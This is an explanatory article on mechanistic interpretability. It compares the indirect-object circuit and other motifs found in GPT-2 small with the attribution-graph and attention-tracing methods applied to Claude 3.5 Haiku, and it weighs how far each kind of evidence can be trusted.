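# Which circuit motifs from GPT-2 studies reappeared in attribution graphs of production language models

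## Transformer circuits and what the GPT-2 studies found

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out which steps lead to its output. Between 2021 and 2024, they did much of their most detailed work on small models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They described circuits, which are sets of connected model components that together produce a given behaviour, and found motifs, which are patterns of computation that recur across circuits. In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model in public use. An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, which internal features influenced each other and the output. Researchers could use these graphs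 to check whether the motifs from GPT-2 small also appear in a production model.

If the motifs found in GPT-2 don't reappear in larger models, the field's most detailed case studies describe little beyond small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with models of at most two layers, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger ones. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn that GPT-2 small may rely on "qualitatively different mechanisms" from larger models trained on more data.

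### How a transformer moves information

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, and 124 million parameters, according to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026).

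After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the model then turns into a probability. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and one contribution from each head and each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore isolate a single head's contribution and ask how much it raises the logit of, say, "Mary". The answer is approximate because the model applies a normalisation step just before the unembedding. Much of the work on GPT-2 small described below started from that question.

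Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one token position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

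A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Each position the head attends to contributes its vector, transformed by $W_V$ and $W_O$, in proportion to its attention weight. GPT-2 also divides the attention scores by a constant and normalises each vector before it enters a head, but this description still holds.

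The formulas separate each head into two circuits. The QK circuit, built from the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines which position the head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from that position. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

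In a transformer with more than one layer, what an earlier head writes into the residual stream can change a later head's query, key, or value (the vector $W_V x_j$). Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. The circuit in GPT-2 small uses all three.

MLP layers are nonlinear and process information within one token position. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their models and reported much less success in understanding them. The best-known GPT-2 study kept them in the model but concentrated on the attention heads. This focus on heads affects any comparison with attribution graphs, which consist mainly of MLP features.

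The last tool is ablation: removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what depends on it.

### The indirect-object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to trace how GPT-2 small performs a task found in natural English, indirect object identification (IOI), from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

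"Interpretability in the Wild" used 15 sentence templates, each in two versions, one for each order of the two names. It filled them with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all single tokens. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference (right name minus wrong name) was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1.

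The 99.3% figure comes from comparing the two names only with each other, not with the rest of the vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. When Mueller and colleagues took the model's most likely token on their own version of the task, it was right 92% of the time, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7% in one run. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found therefore explains how the model picks between Mary and John, but little about why it produces a name at all.

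They first tried ablating heads by setting their outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output. So they replaced each head's output with its mean over matching sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The average over these "ABC" sentences keeps what is constant, such as the information that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name it should be and that one name occurred twice in the original sentence.

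Wang and colleagues invented path patching to find out which heads feed which. The researcher runs the model on an IOI sentence, swaps in one head's output from the matching ABC sentence, and lets the swap reach only one chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query. All other heads along the way stay frozen at their original outputs. If the logit difference drops sharply, that path matters. They started at the logits and worked backwards to the input.

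### The circuit, step by step

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. They make up 18% of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of all head-and-position pairs, because each head matters at only one or a few token positions. Head labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Head class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
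| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repeat and where the earlier copy stands |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the repeat by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the movers away from "John" |
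| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | copies names when the movers are out |

The model first has to detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" to the first and recording the first one's position. To test whether these heads behave the same way outside IOI, Wang and colleagues fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly to a token's earlier copy. Head 0.10 did not show this pattern. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a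 repeated name.

Induction heads provide a second route to the same information. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already stored at "went" that "John" came before. The induction head at the second "John" searches for a position with that label and attends to "went". This is K-composition, because the stored label changes the key. Normally this would raise the logit of "went" as the next word, but in the IOI circuit the output acts as a pointer to the first "John" and a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output comes to play this role, and for lack of time they skipped a check of the weights that would have confirmed the copying and matching.

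Next, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to", where the model must produce its answer. They put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and read the pointer from there, which is V-composition. Their output enters the queries of the mover heads and lowers the attention those heads give to "John", which is Q-composition. The circuit depends heavily on this step, and its logit difference fell to 0.24 when all four S-inhibition heads were ablated.

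What exactly do they pass on? It could be the name to avoid or the place to avoid. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one kind of information was right and the other wrong, and patched the S-inhibition outputs from these into normal runs. With the position reversed and the name intact, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the name reversed and the position intact it only fell to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16, almost a mirror image of normal behaviour. A simple sum fits the results to within about 7% of the normal logit difference:

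$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here each variable is 1 when the signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is unrelated to the sentence. About 70% of the effect thus comes from a pointer to a position in the text. The pointer seems to encode distance, since lengthening the opening before the sentence changed nothing as long as the two "John"s stayed equally far apart. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on new sentences and checked whether different heads among the four carried the two signals. In the best match, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 carried the position signal and 8.10 carried the name signal, but directions within the heads' outputs separated the two signals better than whole heads did.

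Using this information, the name movers attend from "to" back to the names, mostly to "Mary" (an average attention of 0.59), and copy what they attend to into the output. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a mover's OV circuit as if the head had attended there perfectly, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three movers, against less than 20% for an average head. The movers therefore copy names in general, and they favor "Mary" because they attend mostly to it.

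Two heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower those names' logits. They scored 98% on an inverted version of the copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. With both ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 4.07, higher than the full model's. Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces heads that work against the right answer because they hedge the model's predictions, reducing the loss from confident mistakes.

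To check that they had missed no name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, expecting the model to fail at the task. The logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more, and one of the negative movers, 10.7, even began to contribute positively. The team took the eight strongest of these heads that were not already in another class and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two deal mainly with "John". Wang and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

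Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later MLP layer had little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads do the task only when the MLP layers are intact, and the researchers did not claim to know what those layers contribute.

### How well the circuit explains the model

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their account, which passed some of them. One test was faithfulness, meaning that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when all other attention heads are ablated. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

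A circuit can pass this test and still miss half the machinery. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and either is enough. Whoever finds one of them gets a perfect score. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and asks whether the two still behave alike:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model. For random sets, and for whole classes such as all the movers, the gap was small. But when the team searched for the worst set head by head, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, a mixture of movers, induction heads and a previous-token head for which nobody had an interpretation. Something outside the 26 heads was evidently doing related work.

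Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. Once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative movers or the less distinct detectors, was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads showed more easily that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but it did no worse than the full circuit under the head-by-head search.

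On this account, the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could have found the trick without knowing the circuit.

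*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recomputed the 87% figure and found that small changes in method altered it. Ablating individual connections, which matches the circuit diagram more closely than ablating whole heads' outputs, raised the median well above 100%. Replacing outputs with those from a single ABC sentence, instead of an average over ABC sentences, lowered the score. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The paper also argues that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being measured, since averages over ABC sentences preserve the model's tendency to produce a name and zeros would not.

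Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that Wang and colleagues' circuit rarely reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. With the original style of ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding back 63 head-and-position pairs that Wang and colleagues had left out raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a fresh set of prompts, while lowering agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads worked by changing the queries of the S-inhibition heads and movers, so the known circuit was still involved, but the published diagram lacked some of its inputs. The model made only 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so an average over all prompts could hide the circuit's failure to reproduce them.

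None of it overturns the main findings that the mover heads copy, the S-inhibition heads redirect them, and the pointer is real. The published circuit is best taken as a good description of how GPT-2 small usually succeeds on one family of sentences.

The task may also not require this circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a tiny model only on a symbolic version of IOI, with six names and a fixed format. One layer with two heads and no MLP solved it perfectly. One head wrote roughly the sum of both names, the other wrote roughly the right name minus the wrong one, and adding the two cancelled the wrong name. The model trained on all 60 possible inputs, so the result is weak evidence about what English requires, but it shows that a different algorithm can do the same job. Adhikari suggests that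 GPT-2 small's long pipeline reflects everything else the model had to learn. If so, a production model that learned far more could do the job in a third way.

### The lessons the field drew

Other researchers produced similar accounts of how models complete Python docstrings, pick a year later than a given one, and recall which sport an athlete plays, but IOI became the standard example. Wang and colleagues suggested that it mattered beyond GPT-2, comparing such studies to work on model organisms in biology, where detailed study of one species yields findings that hold for others. Their own first look at another model, GPT-2 medium, the next size up, was inconclusive. A small number of heads again wrote directly to the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

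What people took away from this work comes down to five claims about how language models compute:

1. Models copy by induction. They continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and reading off what came next.
2. Dedicated mover heads carry an answer from where it stands in the text to where the model needs it, and other heads steer them by changing their queries.
3. Some components reliably push against the likely answer. Wang and colleagues already had early signs of this outside IOI.
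4. Models hold spare capacity for the same job, and some of it shows only after damage.
5. A head has a job that one can name.

The other claims depend on the fifth, and the IOI study gives mixed evidence for it. The movers copy names in general, and the previous-token heads behave the same way on random tokens as in the task. But the induction heads were doing something other than induction, and on repeated random text most of the movers and backups helped to predict the next token, whether or not names were involved. A label from one task may describe a head well in that task but poorly in general. It also matters whether one expects to find the same job, algorithm or heads in a larger model. A model could do the same job with a different algorithm, as Adhikari's two-head model does, or use the same algorithm without any single head acting as the mover.

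## How attribution graphs describe a production model

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small one attention head at a time, but Anthropic's researchers used a finer unit for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues argue that whole attention heads and MLP layers do too many unrelated jobs across the full range of text to serve as units of explanation. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer, are smaller, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. So the team trained a second network that represents the MLP layers' computation in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often stands for one recognisable concept, such as a word in the prompt, a topic, or a word the model is about to produce.

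Ameisen and colleagues developed the method mainly on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. Several of the best-known figures about the method come from 18L and may not hold for Haiku.

### Replacing MLP layers with features

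The second network is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a trained substitute for all of a model's MLP layers. At each layer $\ell$ it reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at one token position and computes an activation for each of that layer's features:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ determines what one feature responds to. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it passes a threshold, so most features stay off. The transcoder then estimates the output of the layer's MLP from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

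$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrices turn activations back into vectors. A feature that reads from layer 3 has one decoder vector for the MLP output of layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. In an ordinary transcoder, the feature would have only the first of these vectors.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

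$$\sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\| a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The left-hand sum measures how far the estimates are from the real MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$. The right-hand sum is a penalty on active features, where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly a count of active features. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and $c$ sets how soon the tanh levels off.

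The largest transcoders for the two models compare as follows.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The Haiku transcoder has three times as many features as the 18L transcoder, but its error is still almost twice as large and it has more than twice as many active features per token. Tests on 18L therefore probably make the tool look like a better fit for the production model than it is.

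Ameisen and colleagues also ran 18L with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They limited the test to tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the score. The mismatches arose partly because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

Letting features write to all later layers makes the resulting graphs shorter, but it can misrepresent how the model works. Many models keep information available by amplifying it layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. But in the ordinary transcoders' graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced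 each other. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph omits it. Lange and colleagues argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that CLT training encourages unfaithful circuits. Comparing the number of steps in a graph of Claude with the number of stages in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit would therefore be a mistake.

Researchers may not need trained features to trace circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of trained feature, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, however, CLTs and ordinary transcoders both did much better than neurons with weak activations removed, and CLTs did best.

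### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". To explain that output, they built a local replacement model specific to this prompt. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoder features and added error nodes, which correct the transcoder's error at each layer and position. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

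Error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

Freezing the attention weights has the same benefit as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, where it made the model linear. Here the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. Below the threshold, the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which researchers can list one by one. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the weight of the edge between them:

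$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ is a "virtual weight", the amount that one unit of source activation adds to the target's input. A source with activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The virtual weight itself comes from the decoder vectors of the source and the encoder vector of the target:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

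The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ sums every route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target. Some routes follow the residual stream directly, and others pass through the OV circuits of one or more attention heads, scaled by the frozen attention weights. An edge between two token positions therefore always involves attention heads, but the graph shows only their combined effect.

Besides features, a graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors, and the likeliest next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. With the rescaled weights in a matrix $\hat{A}$, they sum the influence along paths of every length:

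$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, an edge that strongly suppresses its target ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds a cruder limit, tracing only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

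Next, the researchers group features by hand. In the acronym prompt, three features were active on "Digital". Each responded to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three fed the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one "supernode". Grouping is often necessary because features are narrower than the concepts people care about. Twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" shared no feature that could be labeled "say 'during'", and larger transcoders gave even narrower features. By contrast, the mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names in general.

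After grouping, the acronym graph had three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran from the word, through features that promote its first letter in the right place, to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

The last step is to test the graph by steering, or raising or lowering a feature's activation in the original model. In the acronym test, the researchers multiplied the activations of one supernode at a time by −1. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured such effects in Claude, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

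### How far to trust the graphs

Steering is a weaker check on the graph than it appears. An experiment that changes a feature and holds attention fixed uses the same decoder vectors and attention weights as the graph, so the direct edges are almost guaranteed to match. The experiment mainly tests whether the effect continues through later features to the output. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and usually reported the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They take this as a sign that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

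In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The influence the graphs assigned to each pair of features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same ranking. They don't name the model, but the evaluations around this test use 18L, so the 0.72 can't be assumed to hold for Claude. They also applied each ablation over one fixed range of layers, a choice they call arbitrary.

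When the researchers disturbed the original 18L and its replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The mismatch grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. A claim that one group of features feeds the next is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain.

Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, which they call existence proofs that a mechanism operates in some contexts, so a motif's absence from the published graphs is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

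Error nodes sometimes prevent a graph from explaining a behavior. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit any feature that another feature keeps switched off. To find these suppressed features, Lindsey and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about a famous person and one about an invented name, and focused on features active in at least one.

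### Why a head attends where it does

For a comparison with GPT-2, the most serious gap in the March 2025 graphs is that they treat attention as frozen. They show what information heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did, and most of the IOI circuit serves to determine where heads attend. A March 2025 graph of the IOI sentence could have a strong edge from "Mary" features to the "Mary" logit, which would match what the mover heads do. The S-inhibition heads would leave no such edge, because they act by changing the mover heads' queries. Steering experiments would not reveal them either, since the researchers held attention fixed in those too.

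Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with induction, one of the simplest known motifs. Their graph of a prompt in which Claude repeats the name after "Aunt" traced the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model attended to that position. They concede that older methods could explain this, so in such cases the new method is a step backwards. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025) that the core remaining problem in understanding attention is how attention patterns form.

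Anthropic published a repair in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score is bilinear: it is linear in the residual stream at the query position and linear in the residual stream at the key position. Suppose one can write each of the two vectors as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error:

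$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + e_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are its activations at the query and key positions. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the head's score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a'_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

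Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution. A positive term means that a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position together raised the head's attention score, and a negative term means that they lowered it. A large term between the query bias and a key feature suggests that the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and includes the usual scaling constant. With 100 features active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest ones.

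QK attributions explain a head's attention, but researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard to work out in a transcoder graph because two features may lie several layers apart, and information can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, like GPT-2 small, five layers allow $13^5$, or 371,293, sequences of heads and skipped layers, not counting the token positions in between.

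Kamath and colleagues avoided this by changing the features. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer. An SAE reconstructs a vector from a small number of active features, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. With features at every layer, each edge spans one layer and can pass through only one head at a time. The attention part of an edge from feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to feature $t$ at position $p_t$ is then

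$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Each term is the head loading of one head $h$. The loading is large if the features are active, the head attends from the target's position to the source's, and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something like the target feature.

Kamath and colleagues had also tried transcoder-like substitutes for the attention layers and SAEs on the attention layers' outputs. Both accumulated more error across the layers, until error nodes dominated the graphs. But the SAEs they settled on do not make the MLP steps linear as transcoders had, so an edge through an MLP layer may hold only for the exact prompt being analyzed.

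With both tools, a researcher can pick an important edge, find the attention heads that carry it, and see which feature pairs made those heads attend where they did. If Claude had a mechanism like S-inhibition, then in the heads that carry the answer, a query-side feature for the repeated name would probably interact negatively with the key-side features for that name.

QK attributions leave part of a head's attention unexplained. They break down the score before the softmax, but attention also depends on the scores at all other positions. A head may attend to "Mary" because "Mary" scores high or because everything else scores low, and researchers have to check the alternatives by hand. Many current models also add token positions in the attention calculation instead of the residual stream, so features alone cannot account for that part of the score. This could matter for any motif that resembles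 the position pointer in IOI.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

A head is a fixed part of a model, so anyone can run head 9.6 of GPT-2 small on new text and check whether it still copies names. But features depend on the transcoder or SAE that researchers trained, and another training run can divide the same computation differently. CLT features also stand in for MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left largely unexplained in GPT-2 small. A mechanism in a graph of Claude may therefore seem new only because the older method could not have found it in GPT-2.

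The two bodies of work also differ in how many prompts support a finding. Wang and colleagues averaged over thousands of sentences with the same structure, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs as "execution traces" of a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, by itself, how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also break up the geometry in which a model represents numbers. To establish a motif, researchers need to find it in graphs of several different prompts.

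Ablating a head tests how much the behaviour depends on it. Steering a feature to a negative multiple of its value shows that the feature can change the output, but the size of the change is weak evidence of its normal contribution. The March 2025 experiments also held attention fixed, which prevented later heads from attending somewhere new after an intervention. They therefore could not detect any self-repair in which later components make up for a damaged one by changing where they attend.

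Given these differences, "the motif recurred" can mean three things, and the evidence for each has to meet a different standard.

The weakest claim is that something in Claude performs the same function as the GPT-2 motif. For suppression, this would require finding components that lower the score of an answer that the rest of the model raises. Steering results and direct effects on the logits can establish this, whatever the components are.

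Showing that two models use the same algorithm takes more evidence, because their intermediate steps must carry the same kind of information and use it in the same way. GPT-2 small uses a position pointer to redirect its mover heads. A model that instead subtracted the repeated name from the output, as Adhikari's two-head model does, would perform the same task with a different algorithm. When the step that distinguishes the algorithms is in a QK circuit, only the July 2025 method or an experiment on queries and keys can show which one the model uses.

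The third standard is that the same kind of component implements the motif. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so a motif can't be matched by looking for head 9.6 in Claude. It meets this standard if a small set of attention heads implements it, as in GPT-2 small, rather than many heads or MLP layers. Head loadings can help to show which is the case, but Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt being studied and do not expect them to play only that role on other prompts.

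Smaller models can also spread work over many heads. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of an attribution score in an ordinary GPT-2, compared with five in a version trained to attend sparsely. Jermyn and colleagues found something similar in an 18-layer model. When they forced each learned attention feature to use a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The IOI study may have found tidy classes of heads partly because it looked for whole heads with large effects on one task.

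### Which models have published graphs

As of December 2026, most of the detailed public evidence about a production model still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, now two years old. This evidence includes Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, Kamath and colleagues' work on attention, and a few smaller additions, such as a graph in Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* of how Claude answers when told to act as a preschool student. Anthropic has also used attribution graphs on a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) lists them among the tools for investigating specific behaviours in its alignment assessment. That work was meant to explain behaviours of concern, not to compare circuit motifs with those in GPT-2.

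Outside Anthropic, researchers have mostly built graphs for small models with public weights. The multi-lab group led by Lindsey and Ameisen describes replications on Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers Gemma-3-4b-it, which also processes images. Most of these graphs keep attention frozen, as in the March 2025 method. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe an exception, a tool for Qwen3-1.7B, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Their tool also replaces the attention layers with sparse, interpretable units, and it lists the feature pairs that made each unit attend where it did.

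There is much less of this work on large open models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits in models as large as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it computes edges only between features in neighbouring layers, so its graphs are not directly comparable with those of Claude. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Anthropic tool for inspecting individual attention heads across many texts. Neuronpedia offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). It can help to check whether a head keeps its role from one text to another, but it does not produce attribution graphs.

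## GPT-2 small examined with the newer tools

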